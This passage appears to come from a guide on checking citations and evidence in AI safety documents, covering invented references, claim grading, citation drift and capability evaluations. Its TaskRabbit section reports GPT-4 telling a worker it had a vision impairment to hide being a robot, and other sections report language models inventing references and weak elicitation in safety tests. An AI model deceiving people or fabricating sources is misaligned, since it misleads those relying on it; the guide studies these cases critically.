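These figures assume that the checker recognises every error in the sample. A checker who notices only 80% of them has an 86% chance of finding at least one in 30 citations, and if they find none, the upper bound rises to about 12%.

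Random sampling is poor at finding a rare but serious error because it gives every claim the same chance of selection, whether the claim is the date of a workshop or the result on which the release decision depends. If a document makes 200 claims and the only false one overturns its conclusion, a sample of 30 includes that claim only 15% of the time, and a sample of 100 includes it half the time. The document's error rate would be 0.5%, far lower than in any of the audited literatures, but its conclusion would still be wrong.

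To estimate the total number of errors, the checker should follow the auditing standard and scale up the sample's result before adding the errors found among the critical claims. Suppose 20 of 200 citations support critical claims and four of those are wrong, while a sample of 30 from the other 180 contains one error. One error in 30 scales up to six in 180, and adding the four already found gives ten in 200, or 5%. Combining the results without scaling would give five errors in 50 checks, or 10%. The six is only a rough estimate, because one error in 30 is compatible with a rate of up to about 15%, or 27 errors among the 180.

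Some of the sampled evidence may be unavailable, especially when the developer cites its own unpublished tests. Replacing the affected claims with ones that are easier to check would bias the sample towards claims with public evidence. The auditing standard suggests first working out the result as if every claim with unavailable evidence were wrong. If that wouldn't change the checker's judgement of the document, the checker can leave those claims unexamined. Otherwise, the checker has to ask the developer for access or find another way to test them.

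## Confirming that the source exists and is the version cited

Before judging whether a source supports a claim, a checker has to obtain the source and confirm that it is the one the author cited. This usually takes only a few minutes per reference, so the checker can do it for the whole reference list, even if there is time to read only a sample of the sources closely.

### The procedure

There are five steps:

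1. Resolve the identifier. Most journal articles have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to the publisher's page. Preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review, have a number from the archive that hosts them. Web pages usually have only an address.
2. Compare the title, authors and year given there with those in the reference.
3. Open the document itself, because abstracts and database entries can be wrong or out of date.
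4. Record the document's version and date, and the date of the check.
5. Save a copy and put its file name in the claim register.

If the identifier is missing or leads nowhere, the checker can search for the exact title, then look through the journal issue or conference proceedings that the reference names. Page numbers can also help reveal a false reference. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027), a study of references in computing education papers, describes one to page 974 of a proceedings volume in which no paper starts on that page.

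Comparing the listed authors with those on the paper is important even when the DOI works. Denny and colleagues found another reference that gives the right DOI and conference for a real paper, "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", but names three prominent researchers who did not write it. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2025 in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a copyright case that Stanford CIS (2025) counts among the high-profile cases of AI errors in court. An Anthropic data scientist, testifying as an expert, cited a real article with the right link, journal and year but the wrong title and authors. Anthropic's lawyers told the court that they had used Claude to format the reference.

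In both examples the work exists, so the checker should record a bibliographic error in the register, not a fabricated reference. But a writer with the paper open would be unlikely to get every author's name wrong, so the checker should take extra care with any claim that relies on that paper.

Some mismatches have harmless explanations. Denny and colleagues' paper is dated 2027 because it is for a conference in February of that year, but it was available in 2026. Databases also contain mistakes. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match the records of ACM, a large computing publisher. In 229 of them, the published PDF was correct and only ACM's data was wrong.

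### Why a working link proves little

A working link may lead to the wrong source. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reproduces a reference to a nonexistent 2022 paper on AI for language learning. The link in the reference leads to a real paper about a language model called Canine, so software that only looks for dead links would not flag it.

The right page may also have changed since the author cited it. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. It listed 2,184 on 10 October and 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. A citation of the database without a date could refer to any of these counts. The company Vaquill AI (2026) avoids this problem on its page about the database by giving the date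 of its visit, the date of the last update and the number of cases. It bases its own counts on a data file it downloaded on the day of its visit.

Papers change between versions too. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested AI tools for legal research. Stanford HAI's summary of the preprint puts the error rate of one tool, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, at more than 34%, but the journal version gives 33%. Either number can be correct, depending on which version the author cites.

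Two versions of one study can also look like two studies. Denny and colleagues cite two preprints as evidence that invented references are becoming more common, one by Yin and others (June 2026) and *LLM hallucinations in the wild* by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026). These are the same study, posted in two archives with the authors listed in a different order. A checker who compared only the first authors' names would count the evidence twice.

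Safety documents often cite system cards, which developers sometimes correct after publication. If the current version of a source differs from the one the author cited, the checker should judge the claim against the cited version and then note whether the current version still supports it. A public web archive may have a copy of the cited version. If no copy survives, the checker should mark the source as "not available" in the register.

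### How language models come to invent references

*Comparison of reference management software with new artificial intelligence-based tools* explains that a language model generates text from statistical patterns in its training data. Nothing in that process checks whether a reference exists. A model without a search tool writes a reference in the same way as any other text, with a title that suits the topic and the names of authors who might have written about it. It may reproduce a famous paper's details correctly because they appeared many times in its training data, but for an obscure paper it may fill the gaps with details that merely sound right.

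In the references that Zhao and colleagues studied, real researchers named in invented references had 68.8% more publications than researchers in comparable real references, so the models seem more likely to produce names that appear often.

Early chatbots often invented references. *AI-assisted peer review* reports that Walters and Wilder checked 636 references in literature reviews written by ChatGPT and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%. Tools that search the literature do much better. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a small test on a topic in children's surgery, two reviewers could verify all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool. DeepSeek had invented 13 of its 39 references, and ChatGPT-4o had invented 5 of 33.

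An invented reference gets into print only if the author doesn't open the source, but that author may never have used a language model. Sakai and colleagues note that authors also copy references from Google Scholar and reference managers, where some entries may already be false. A checker who finds a fabricated reference can therefore record that the work doesn't exist, but shouldn't accuse the author of using AI on that evidence alone.

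### How common invented references are

Zhao and colleagues used software to search two large indexes for the titles of 111 million references, which came from 2.5 million papers in four archives. The software found 95.1% of the titles. They then used a language model to remove websites and other non-academic sources, corrected titles that the software had misread, and searched Google Scholar for the rest. Some titles remained unmatched even in papers from before ChatGPT, because of formatting problems and gaps in the indexes. They treated the rate of unmatched titles in those earlier papers as normal and counted only the excess after 2022 as invented.

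By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references in arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), 0.21% in bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles) and 1.91% in SSRN (social science and law). If the trends lasted until December, the four archives gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

Zhao and colleagues inspected many unmatched references by hand, but mainly to learn why the matching had failed. Their total is a statistical estimate, and they did not confirm that each reference was false. It could be too high if something other than invented references made matching harder after 2022. It could also be too low, because the method passes any real title, even with invented authors. At the Google Scholar step, they accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so an invented reference could pass once enough authors had copied it. They found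 that such entries are becoming more common.

In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) report a stricter audit of PubMed Central. For each of the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed number, an identifier for biomedical papers, they compared the cited title with the title on record for that number. They filtered out mismatches caused by formatting slips, partly with a language model, and searched four databases for the remaining cited titles. They called a reference fabricated only if none of the databases contained its title.

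Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. This rate counts fabricated references rather than affected papers, as Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) makes clear. In early 2026, one in 277 papers, or about 36 per 10,000, had at least one fabricated reference.

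To test the software, three reviewers independently checked 500 entries without knowing its verdicts. They found that 91% of the references it called fabricated were in fact fabricated, so around 360 of the 4,046 may be false alarms. The reviewers' kappa was 0.71, which Topaz and colleagues describe as agreement in about seven of every ten cases, but kappa corrects for chance agreement, so the reviewers must have agreed more often than that. The test didn't measure how many fabricated references the software missed. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists this among the audit's limitations, along with the exclusion of references that had no PubMed number.

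The rate of one in 24,000 biomedical references given earlier comes from this audit and is probably a large underestimate, because most invented references may be among the 23% that Topaz and colleagues left out. An invented paper has no PubMed number of its own, so the audit could detect it only if the reference carried another paper's number. Each paper had about 39 references with PubMed numbers, so the audit's rate for late 2025 was roughly 0.013% of references, about a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% for the same archive.

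Two smaller studies relied much more on checking by hand. Sakai and colleagues examined 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language technology, in 2024 and 2025. Their software looked at references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv and searched for the titles in several databases. To compare two titles, it counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

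similarity = 1 − edits ÷ length of the longer title

A title passed if its similarity was at least 0.9, so a 60-character title could differ by up to six characters. This left 4,104 suspicious references in 2,950 papers. Sakai and colleagues followed the links and identifiers in these references or searched the web, stopping at the first confirmed fake in each paper. They counted a reference as fake if they couldn't find the work, or if the closest match differed in at least two details, such as the authors and the venue.

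The researchers confirmed fake references in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Nine in ten of the papers the software flagged had no confirmed fakes. About 5% of papers with only one flagged reference had a fake, compared with 77% of those with four or more. The study misses invented references to books, websites and most journals, as well as real titles with false authors.

Denny and colleagues looked for false authors. From 113,588 references in computing education papers published since 2021, they picked 464 candidates: 225 had a real title but the wrong authors, and 239 had a title that the software couldn't find. One reviewer searched for each work online, and a second reviewer checked those with no credible record. They confirmed that 30 references, in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026, were false. Thirteen were entirely invented. The other 17 combined a real title with at least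 some invented authors, so a checker who searched only for the title would have missed them.

Almost 74,000 references had no match in ACM's records, but Denny and colleagues followed up only the 904 that seemed to cite a computing education venue. They would have missed a reference to an invented psychology paper, for example.

Journals don't reliably remove invented references. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. According to Columbia Nursing, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when Topaz and colleagues did their audit. So a checker shouldn't assume that a source exists just because a peer-reviewed paper cites it.

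None of these rates applies directly to system cards or risk reports, which often cite web pages and company documents that the studies mostly excluded. Zhao and colleagues expect invented references to be more common in government reports and corporate documents, where no index lists all the possible sources. They give no rate for such documents, but they cite a news report about fake citations in the *Make America Healthy Again Report*. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...*, describes a similar problem at the consulting firm KPMG. OECD's *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026) reports that Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* contained quotations that ChatGPT and Claude had invented or misattributed. A checker should therefore confirm the references and also trace quotations to an original text or recording.

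### Invented cases in court

In a 2023 brief for *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the two lawyers supplied copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A checker should therefore get each source from its publisher or an independent archive, not from the person who cited it.

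Citations in a correction need the same check. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes an appeal in which a lawyer cited six nonexistent cases in the opening brief. In the reply brief, the lawyer acknowledged "a serious error" but cited more invented cases, and the total reached 23.

In most of the 2,334 cases in Charlotin's database, a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the count leaves out any cases that nobody noticed. The quarterly numbers fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the unfinished fourth quarter. According to Robert, Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools. But some errors may also have become harder to spot. In February, a US appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (cited in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

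Commercial legal tools try to prevent invented cases through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. Magesh and colleagues put just over 200 legal questions to three such tools, and to GPT-4 without a database, and reviewed the answers by hand. They first judged whether each answer was correct. If it was, they checked whether the cited sources supported it, and called the answer "misgrounded" if one didn't. For example, an answer that correctly said the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage would be misgrounded if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning.

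In the test, an answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives a rate of about 17% for the best of the three legal research tools, 33% for the worst, and 43% for GPT-4. These rates don't measure how often the tools invented cases, because many of the errors could involve real cases. The tools have also changed since the test, so LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the results with caution.

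Magesh and colleagues found that the "linked hallucination-free legal citations" LexisNexis advertised for its tool Lexis+ AI were hallucination-free only in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. When the researchers asked the tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it named a real case that a different judge had decided, so a search for the case would have found it. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a search in the citator KeyCite won't catch a real case cited for the wrong point. Magesh and colleagues consider these errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer can find them only by reading the source and comparing it with the claim.

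## Reading the source against the claim

Once the checker has the right version of a source, they must decide whether it supports the claim. Tamas and Kamminga divide this decision into textual entailment (whether the source contains anything that supports or contradicts the claim), validity (whether good evidence backs what the source says) and transferability (whether it still applies in the setting the claim is about). Their students' spreadsheets documented only textual entailment. Someone grading a safety document should also judge transferability, because a result can hold for the model and users tested but not for those in the claim, and should record any doubts about validity in a separate note.

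### Comparing the passage with the claim

The checker starts by finding the passage that the document's author most likely relied on. One passage can be enough to support a claim, but a footnote or limitations section may retract something stated in the abstract, so it helps to search those too. Showing that a source doesn't support a claim takes longer, because the checker has to go through the whole source, including charts and supplementary files, and search for synonyms and numbers as well as the claim's own words.

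Suppose a system card contains the claim "Monitoring cuts rule-breaking by AI agents by two-thirds" and cites an invented company report with this passage:

> We introduced a monitor for our coding agent in May. Our reviewers found rule-breaking in 36 of the 600 sessions they read from April and 12 of the 600 they read from June. We also released a new version of the agent in May, which may explain part of the drop.

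It is easy to read a claim's wording into its source, so the checker first writes down what the passage shows without looking at the claim. That might be: "Reviewers found rule-breaking in 6% of one coding agent's sessions in April and 2% in June. The monitor and a new version of the agent both arrived in between." The checker then compares the claim with the passage on five points:

| Point | Claim | Passage |
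|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI agents | One company's coding agent, in two versions |
| Setting | No limits | 1,200 sessions that the company's own reviewers read |
| Quantity | A fall of two-thirds | From 36 to 12 in 600, which is a fall of two-thirds |
| Certainty | Stated as a general fact | The new version "may explain part of the fall" |
| Causal language | Monitoring "cuts" rule-breaking | A before-and-after comparison, with another change in the same month |

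The passage matches the claim only on the quantity. The worst problem is the word "cuts", because the passage gives no way to separate the monitor's effect from the new version's. The company could have justified the word by running the monitor on a random half of the sessions and comparing the two halves. Words such as "prevents", "because" and "leads to" need the same scrutiny.

The checker can also use the comparison to propose a correction: "Reviewers found rule-breaking in 6% of our coding agent's sessions in April and 2% in June, after we had introduced a monitor and a new version of the agent."

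### Five grades

So far, "supported" and "unsupported" have been nearly enough for the claim register. A five-grade scale gives the document's authors more information about what to fix. The examples in this table all cite the report about the monitor.

| Grade | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | A careful reader of the source would accept the whole claim, with no more than simple arithmetic. | "In June, reviewers found rule-breaking in 2% of the 600 sessions they read." |
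| Partly supported | The source establishes the main finding, but only after the checker narrows, weakens or corrects the claim. | "Monitoring cuts rule-breaking by AI agents by two-thirds." |
| Unsupported | The source establishes neither the finding nor its opposite. | "The monitor detects most rule-breaking." |
| Contradicted | The claim and the source cannot both be right. | "Reviewers found no rule-breaking after the monitor arrived." |
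| Cannot be checked | The checker can't obtain the source, or the part of it that the claim depends on. | "The fall was steepest in long sessions", with a reference to an unpublished appendix. |

A claim drops from supported to partly supported if the checker would have to change its meaning to make it match the source. Leaving out a condition lowers the rating, but rounding a figure does not. In an example from Mogull, a study was cited for the claim that retinol in the blood had no association with later cancer, when the study had found this only for breast cancer. Mogull counts this as a minor error, but a similar omission in a critical claim could overturn a safety document's conclusion.

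To separate partly supported from unsupported, the checker crosses out everything in the claim that the source doesn't establish. The claim is partly supported if a finding remains, and unsupported if only the topic or the fact that someone ran a test remains. Mogull also describes an article cited for the claim that alcohol increases the risk of oesophageal cancer. The article is about treatment and never mentions causes, so nothing in the claim remains.

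An unsupported claim counts as contradicted only if it and the source can't both be true. The report on the monitor doesn't mention how much rule-breaking the monitor detected, so it may well have detected most of it. Some audits are less strict. Mogull lists as a contradiction a paper's claim that its human subjects had blood lead levels below those usually associated with kidney problems. The paper cited a study of lead poisoning in which rats still had kidney problems after their lead levels returned to normal. But a claim about people and a finding about rats can both be true, so on this scale the claim is unsupported.

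Small errors are an exception. If a developer writes 221 testers and the source has 212, the claim conflicts with the source but stands once someone corrects the figure, so it is partly supported. "Contradicted" is for claims that the author would have to withdraw.

"Unsupported" means that the checker searched the source and found no support for the claim, while "cannot be checked" means that the checker could not search the source. Claims labeled "no evidence cited" keep that label because there is no source to compare them with.

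Some earlier verdicts change on this scale. The claim that an input filter blocks 96% of jailbreak attempts becomes partly supported, because the test did show that rate, but only for one set of English prompts. The claim that Larch's two reviewers found only textbook material becomes contradicted, because one of them thought an answer went further. Unsupported and contradicted claims correspond to major errors in the medical audits, and partly supported claims correspond roughly to minor ones.

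### Grading by two people

Even with written rules, careful people will disagree about some claims. Two checkers should therefore grade the same claims separately, without seeing each other's notes, and measure their agreement before they discuss anything. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of claims that both checkers graded the same, and *p*ₑ is the share they would grade the same by chance if each assigned grades at random in their usual proportions. Suppose checkers A and B grade 100 claims. To keep the table small, "not supported" covers both unsupported and contradicted claims.

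| | B: supported | B: partly supported | B: not supported | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: supported | 60 | 8 | 2 | 70 |
| A: partly supported | 4 | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| A: not supported | 1 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| Total for B | 65 | 21 | 14 | 100 |

A and B agree on 60 + 10 + 10 = 80 claims, so *p*ₒ is 0.80. A graded 70% of the claims as supported and B graded 65%, so both would choose "supported" by chance for 0.70 × 0.65 = 45.5% of claims. Adding the same products for the other grades (0.16 × 0.21 and 0.14 × 0.14) gives a *p*ₑ of about 0.508. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.508) ÷ (1 − 0.508), or about 0.59.

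That is moderate agreement by the criteria of Landis and Koch (1977), which Jergas and Baethge used to judge the medical audits. Seventeen of the 20 disagreements involve the grade "partly supported", so the checkers should look first at how they apply that grade.

The plain percentage of agreement can be misleading when a document has few errors. Suppose two checkers each flag four of 100 claims, with no overlap. They agree on 92% of the claims, yet kappa is slightly below zero (−0.04) because they haven't agreed on a single error. A high kappa doesn't prove accuracy either, since two people can misread a source in the same way.

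To settle a disagreement, the checkers first compare the passages they relied on, in case one missed a footnote. If they understood the claim differently, its wording is ambiguous and the developer should clarify it. If they understood a grading rule differently, they should rewrite the rule and regrade every claim it affects, including those on which they agreed. A third person can decide any remaining disagreements. Choosing the more lenient grade, as Marcus and colleagues did, protects the document's authors from unfair criticism, but it could hide a real problem in a critical claim, so the register should show both grades for critical claims.

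Grading every claim twice takes a lot of work. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, a study of citations in muscle disease research, Greenberg (2009) had a second investigator check the extracted statements and citations for 17% of the papers, including every paper with original data. In a safety document, the second checker could similarly grade all the critical claims and a sample of the others.

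### Tracing a claim to its first source

A cited source may only be repeating someone else's finding. The checker then follows its citation, and the next one, until they reach the people who examined the patients, ran the test or did the survey. At each link, the checker copies the exact wording and its date into the register. Reading the wordings from oldest to newest makes citation drift easier to see, for example where an author dropped a "may" or left out which patients a study covered.

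The checker still grades the claim against the source its author cited. If the claim would get a different grade against the original source, the register should show that grade too. The checker should also note when several citations lead back to the same data.

Greenberg, a neurologist, traced the citations for a single claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, the protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Greenberg searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and found 242 English-language papers that discussed the relevant molecules. From each paper, Greenberg copied the statements about the claim, recorded the citations behind them (675 in total) and classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. Greenberg then used software to follow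 the chains of citations from paper to paper.

Greenberg compared ten papers that reported original data. The four that supported the claim all came from one laboratory and received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten papers. The other six weakened or refuted the claim. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined muscle from a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Nobody published a rebuttal of the critical data, and most authors didn't cite it.

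Greenberg calls this citation bias. A checker who only follows citations backwards will probably miss it, because they will see only the papers that earlier authors chose to cite. The checker should therefore also search for other studies of the same question.

Citing reviews in place of data made the claim look stronger still. By 2007, the supportive citations formed 220,553 chains, or "citation paths". Of all the paths in the network, 63% ran through one review article and 95% through four reviews by the same research group. The number of paths measures evidence poorly, because an author who cites a review adds every chain that leads on from it. The 220,553 paths came from 636 supportive citations and the four papers from one laboratory, two of which probably reported mostly the same data.

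Some authors also presented a hypothesis as fact. Greenberg followed a narrower claim, that amyloid accumulates before other abnormalities appear, through 27 papers and 37 citations. One paper stated that the appearance of certain amyloid deposits "precedes" other damage, but its source said only that the deposits "may represent early changes". Greenberg calls nine of the 37 citations dead end citations because the cited papers contained nothing about the timing.

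A few misreadings can spread widely through later citations. One team found neither amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and found them in only a "few fibres" in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as confirmation, and over the next ten years those citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths. Greenberg also examined nine successful proposals for US National Institutes of Health grants, and eight had similar problems.

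The study covers only one claim, so it can't show how common such distortions are. Greenberg also did not test experimentally whether the claim is true. In a simulation, Greenberg added citations of the critical papers wherever authors had made a supportive claim and equivalent critical evidence was available. Five of the six critical papers then ranked among the most authoritative in the network, so the choice of citations was enough to explain their obscurity.

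### A letter about opioid addiction

A claim can also change when authors cite the original source directly. In a five-sentence letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Porter and Jick (1980) reported on 39,946 hospital patients. Of these, 11,882 had received at least one narcotic, and Porter and Jick found only four reasonably well documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it. They concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients without such a history, despite the widespread use of narcotics in hospitals. The letter's title, *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics*, already left out the hospital setting and the patients' history.

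Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, examined citations of the letter up to March 2017. Two reviewers independently assessed how each of 608 citing articles described the letter's conclusions. Of these, 439 articles (72.2%) used the letter to support the claim that patients who take opioids rarely become addicted, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the patients it described were in hospital. Citations rose considerably after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1995. By comparison, 11 other letters that the journal published around the same time were cited a median of 11 times.

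Porter and Jick did conclude that addiction was rare in the patients they studied, so the 72.2% isn't an error rate. Authors went wrong when they applied the result to people taking opioids for chronic pain. According to CBS News, Jick said that the letter was only about short-term use in hospital and had no bearing on long-term use by outpatients. Leung and colleagues don't report how many articles both called addiction rare and left out the hospital setting, but their two totals imply at least 322, or 53%. The journal added an editor's note to warn readers about these citations.

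Later accounts also misreported the 2017 analysis. Leung and colleagues wrote that they believed the citation pattern had "contributed" to the opioid crisis. This was a judgement, because their data covered what authors wrote, not how doctors responded. JournalFeed dropped the hedge in its headline, *How A 5-Sentence NEJM Letter Caused the Opioid Epidemic*. In *How 2 Science Papers From The ‘80s Helped Spark The Opioid Crisis*, BuzzFeed News reported that about 80% of the citations were uncritical uses of the letter to justify opioids, but 80.8% was the share of articles that didn't mention the hospital setting. BuzzFeed News also dated 183,000 overdose deaths to the years from 1990 to 2015, while Leung and colleagues had counted from 1999.

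### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

One well-known claim about AI deception is that OpenAI's GPT-4 tricked a person into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. One Foot Tsunami's *GPT-4 Is a Liar* (2023) quotes a news report that says the model hired someone on TaskRabbit, a site for finding people to do small jobs, "by telling them it was vision impaired".

The news report drew on OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes a test where the model messaged a TaskRabbit worker to get a CAPTCHA solved. The worker asked whether it was a robot. "When prompted to reason out loud", the model reasoned that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker provided the results. OpenAI also reported that the tested versions were ineffective at replicating autonomously, which was the ability the testers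 were assessing. The same account appears in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), so an author who cites both has only one source.

The card isn't the first source, because the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside group, ran the test. The evaluation team there, which later became METR, published a partly redacted transcript. According to ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, the test went like this:

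1. The researchers' prompt told the model to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. The prompt supplied a TaskRabbit login, a fake name and the details of a debit card with $250.
2. The model hired a worker, who opened the account. A researcher did the clicking and typing on the model's instructions, because the team had not yet built a browsing tool.
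3. The model tried to log in to 2Captcha and met a CAPTCHA. It proposed giving the puzzle to another copy of itself. A researcher replaced this with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.
4. The model asked the worker for help, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA. The site then showed a second one.
5. The worker asked whether the model was a robot, and the model generated the excuse about its eyesight.
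6. The worker solved the second CAPTCHA, but it timed out before the model could submit the answer. The researcher ended the test there.

The card includes the lie but not the hiring, so it only partly supports the claim that the model hired the worker by pretending to be vision impaired. The transcript contradicts the claim, because the worker had opened the account and solved a CAPTCHA before the model lied. OpenAI's description matches the transcript but leaves out the instruction to hire someone, the hint and the time-out. Without these details, a reader could easily conclude that the model thought of the plan itself and that the plan worked. ARC Evals let researchers help so that it could explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. The test is therefore poor evidence of what GPT-4 could do alone.

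Other retellings changed different details. In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Can Lie on TaskRabbit*, the model poses as "a blind worker" on the site, although it was the customer. A writer in The Spectator Australia added that it lied partly "to protect itself", a motive that appears in neither the card nor the transcript. Futurism's *No, I’m not a robot* instead makes the model look less deceptive by reporting that it "was prompted" to hide that it was a robot. According to the card, it was prompted only to reason out loud.

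Knowing about the researchers' help doesn't always prevent an overclaim. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes the hint but still presents the test as a demonstration of the generality and agency that an artificial general intelligence should have. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about surprising AI behaviour, describes the researchers' role in detail but leaves out the time-out. It also says that the worker was "convinced" and that the incident "proved" the model's competency for social manipulation. The transcript shows only that the worker went on helping. Someone who had already opened an account and solved one puzzle might have solved another whatever the model replied, so this one conversation can show that the model produced a lie but not how well its lies work.

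The shorter versions do seem to be right that the lie was the model's own. The transcript marks it as text that the model generated, and the researchers' hint contained nothing about eyesight. But the prompt included a fake name, and ARC Evals describe the prompt's opening without reproducing it, so an outside checker would have to grade the claim that nobody had told the model to hide what it was as "cannot be checked". The transcript does support this version: "In a test, an early version of GPT-4 that researchers had told to hire a person on TaskRabbit falsely told the worker that it had a vision impairment."

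## Checking safety claims against evaluation results

People cite the TaskRabbit test to show what a model can do, but to justify a release, developers more often need to show that a model can't do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Their evidence is usually a low test score. A checker can quickly confirm that the score in a system card matches the one in the appendix. But the score supports the safety claim only if several other claims are also true, and developers often leave some of them out.

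### From a score to a safety claim

The argument has four steps:

1. The test measures an ability that someone would need in order to cause the harm.
2. The testers got the model to perform about as well as a determined user could.
3. The score is below a threshold that the developer chose before seeing the result.
4. A model below that threshold could not cause the harm.

Each step needs its own row in the claim register, marked "unstated" if the developer doesn't mention it.

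One result in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card is detailed enough to follow through all four. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an engineer two to eight hours. Anthropic tested it on 45 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, and set the threshold at half of them, or 22.5. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average, below the threshold.

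The 45 problems include every problem that would take more than an hour, so some are probably easier than the tasks Anthropic had in mind. That makes the test conservative, because a model that fails on easier problems should do worse on harder ones. But all the problems are bug fixes in one programming language, and the claim is about a wide range of tasks.

Elicitation is a bigger worry here. On the full set of 500 problems, Anthropic found that a prompt urging the model to use its tools heavily and write its own tests raised the score from 80.84% to 81.4%, or about three more problems. On the 45 hard problems, the model was only 1.26 problems short of the threshold. If Anthropic used the ordinary prompt for the hard problems, and half of the gain would have come from them, the better prompt would have put the model above the threshold.

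The fourth step is also weak, since it is hard to see why fixing 51% of these bugs rather than 47% would make a model unsafe. The claim is not critical, though, because Anthropic had already adopted the security measures that crossing this threshold would require. The table of evidence in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) gives the result of 21.24 without the threshold, so a reader has to go back to the system card to learn how close they were.

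### What the developer tested

A test's format can hide a difference between models. OpenAI gave its o3 model a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory protocols, where the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compare this with later results from SecureBio, which makes the test. In SecureBio's recommended version, the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published that recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but anyone who cites the 59% today should mention the format.

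The checker should also confirm which model was tested. In the February risk report, a column headed "Claude Opus 4.6 performance" includes a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with a model scored 63%, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic gives the ratio as 2.53, below its threshold of 2.8. According to a note under the result, Anthropic had not repeated the trial, so the model used was Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. A writer who copied the figure without the note would attribute it to the wrong model.

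The margin of error, which Anthropic gives as 13 percentage points either way, also matters here. A score of 76% would be about three times the control group's. Anthropic wasn't using this result to argue that Opus 4.6 was safe without protection, since it already applied its stronger safeguards to both models. If a developer did use it that way, the checker would have to object that the threshold lies inside the margin of error.

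### How hard the testers tried

A low score may mean only that the testers didn't get the best out of the model. In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman examined published tests for dangerous capabilities, mainly from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The resulting article, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, includes several cases where better elicitation changed the result:

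- Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the score to give the model several attempts, and got about 0.72.
- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation. On one set, performance rose from 5% to 100%.
- Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some of the research tasks in a collection called RE-Bench. METR had already got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks.

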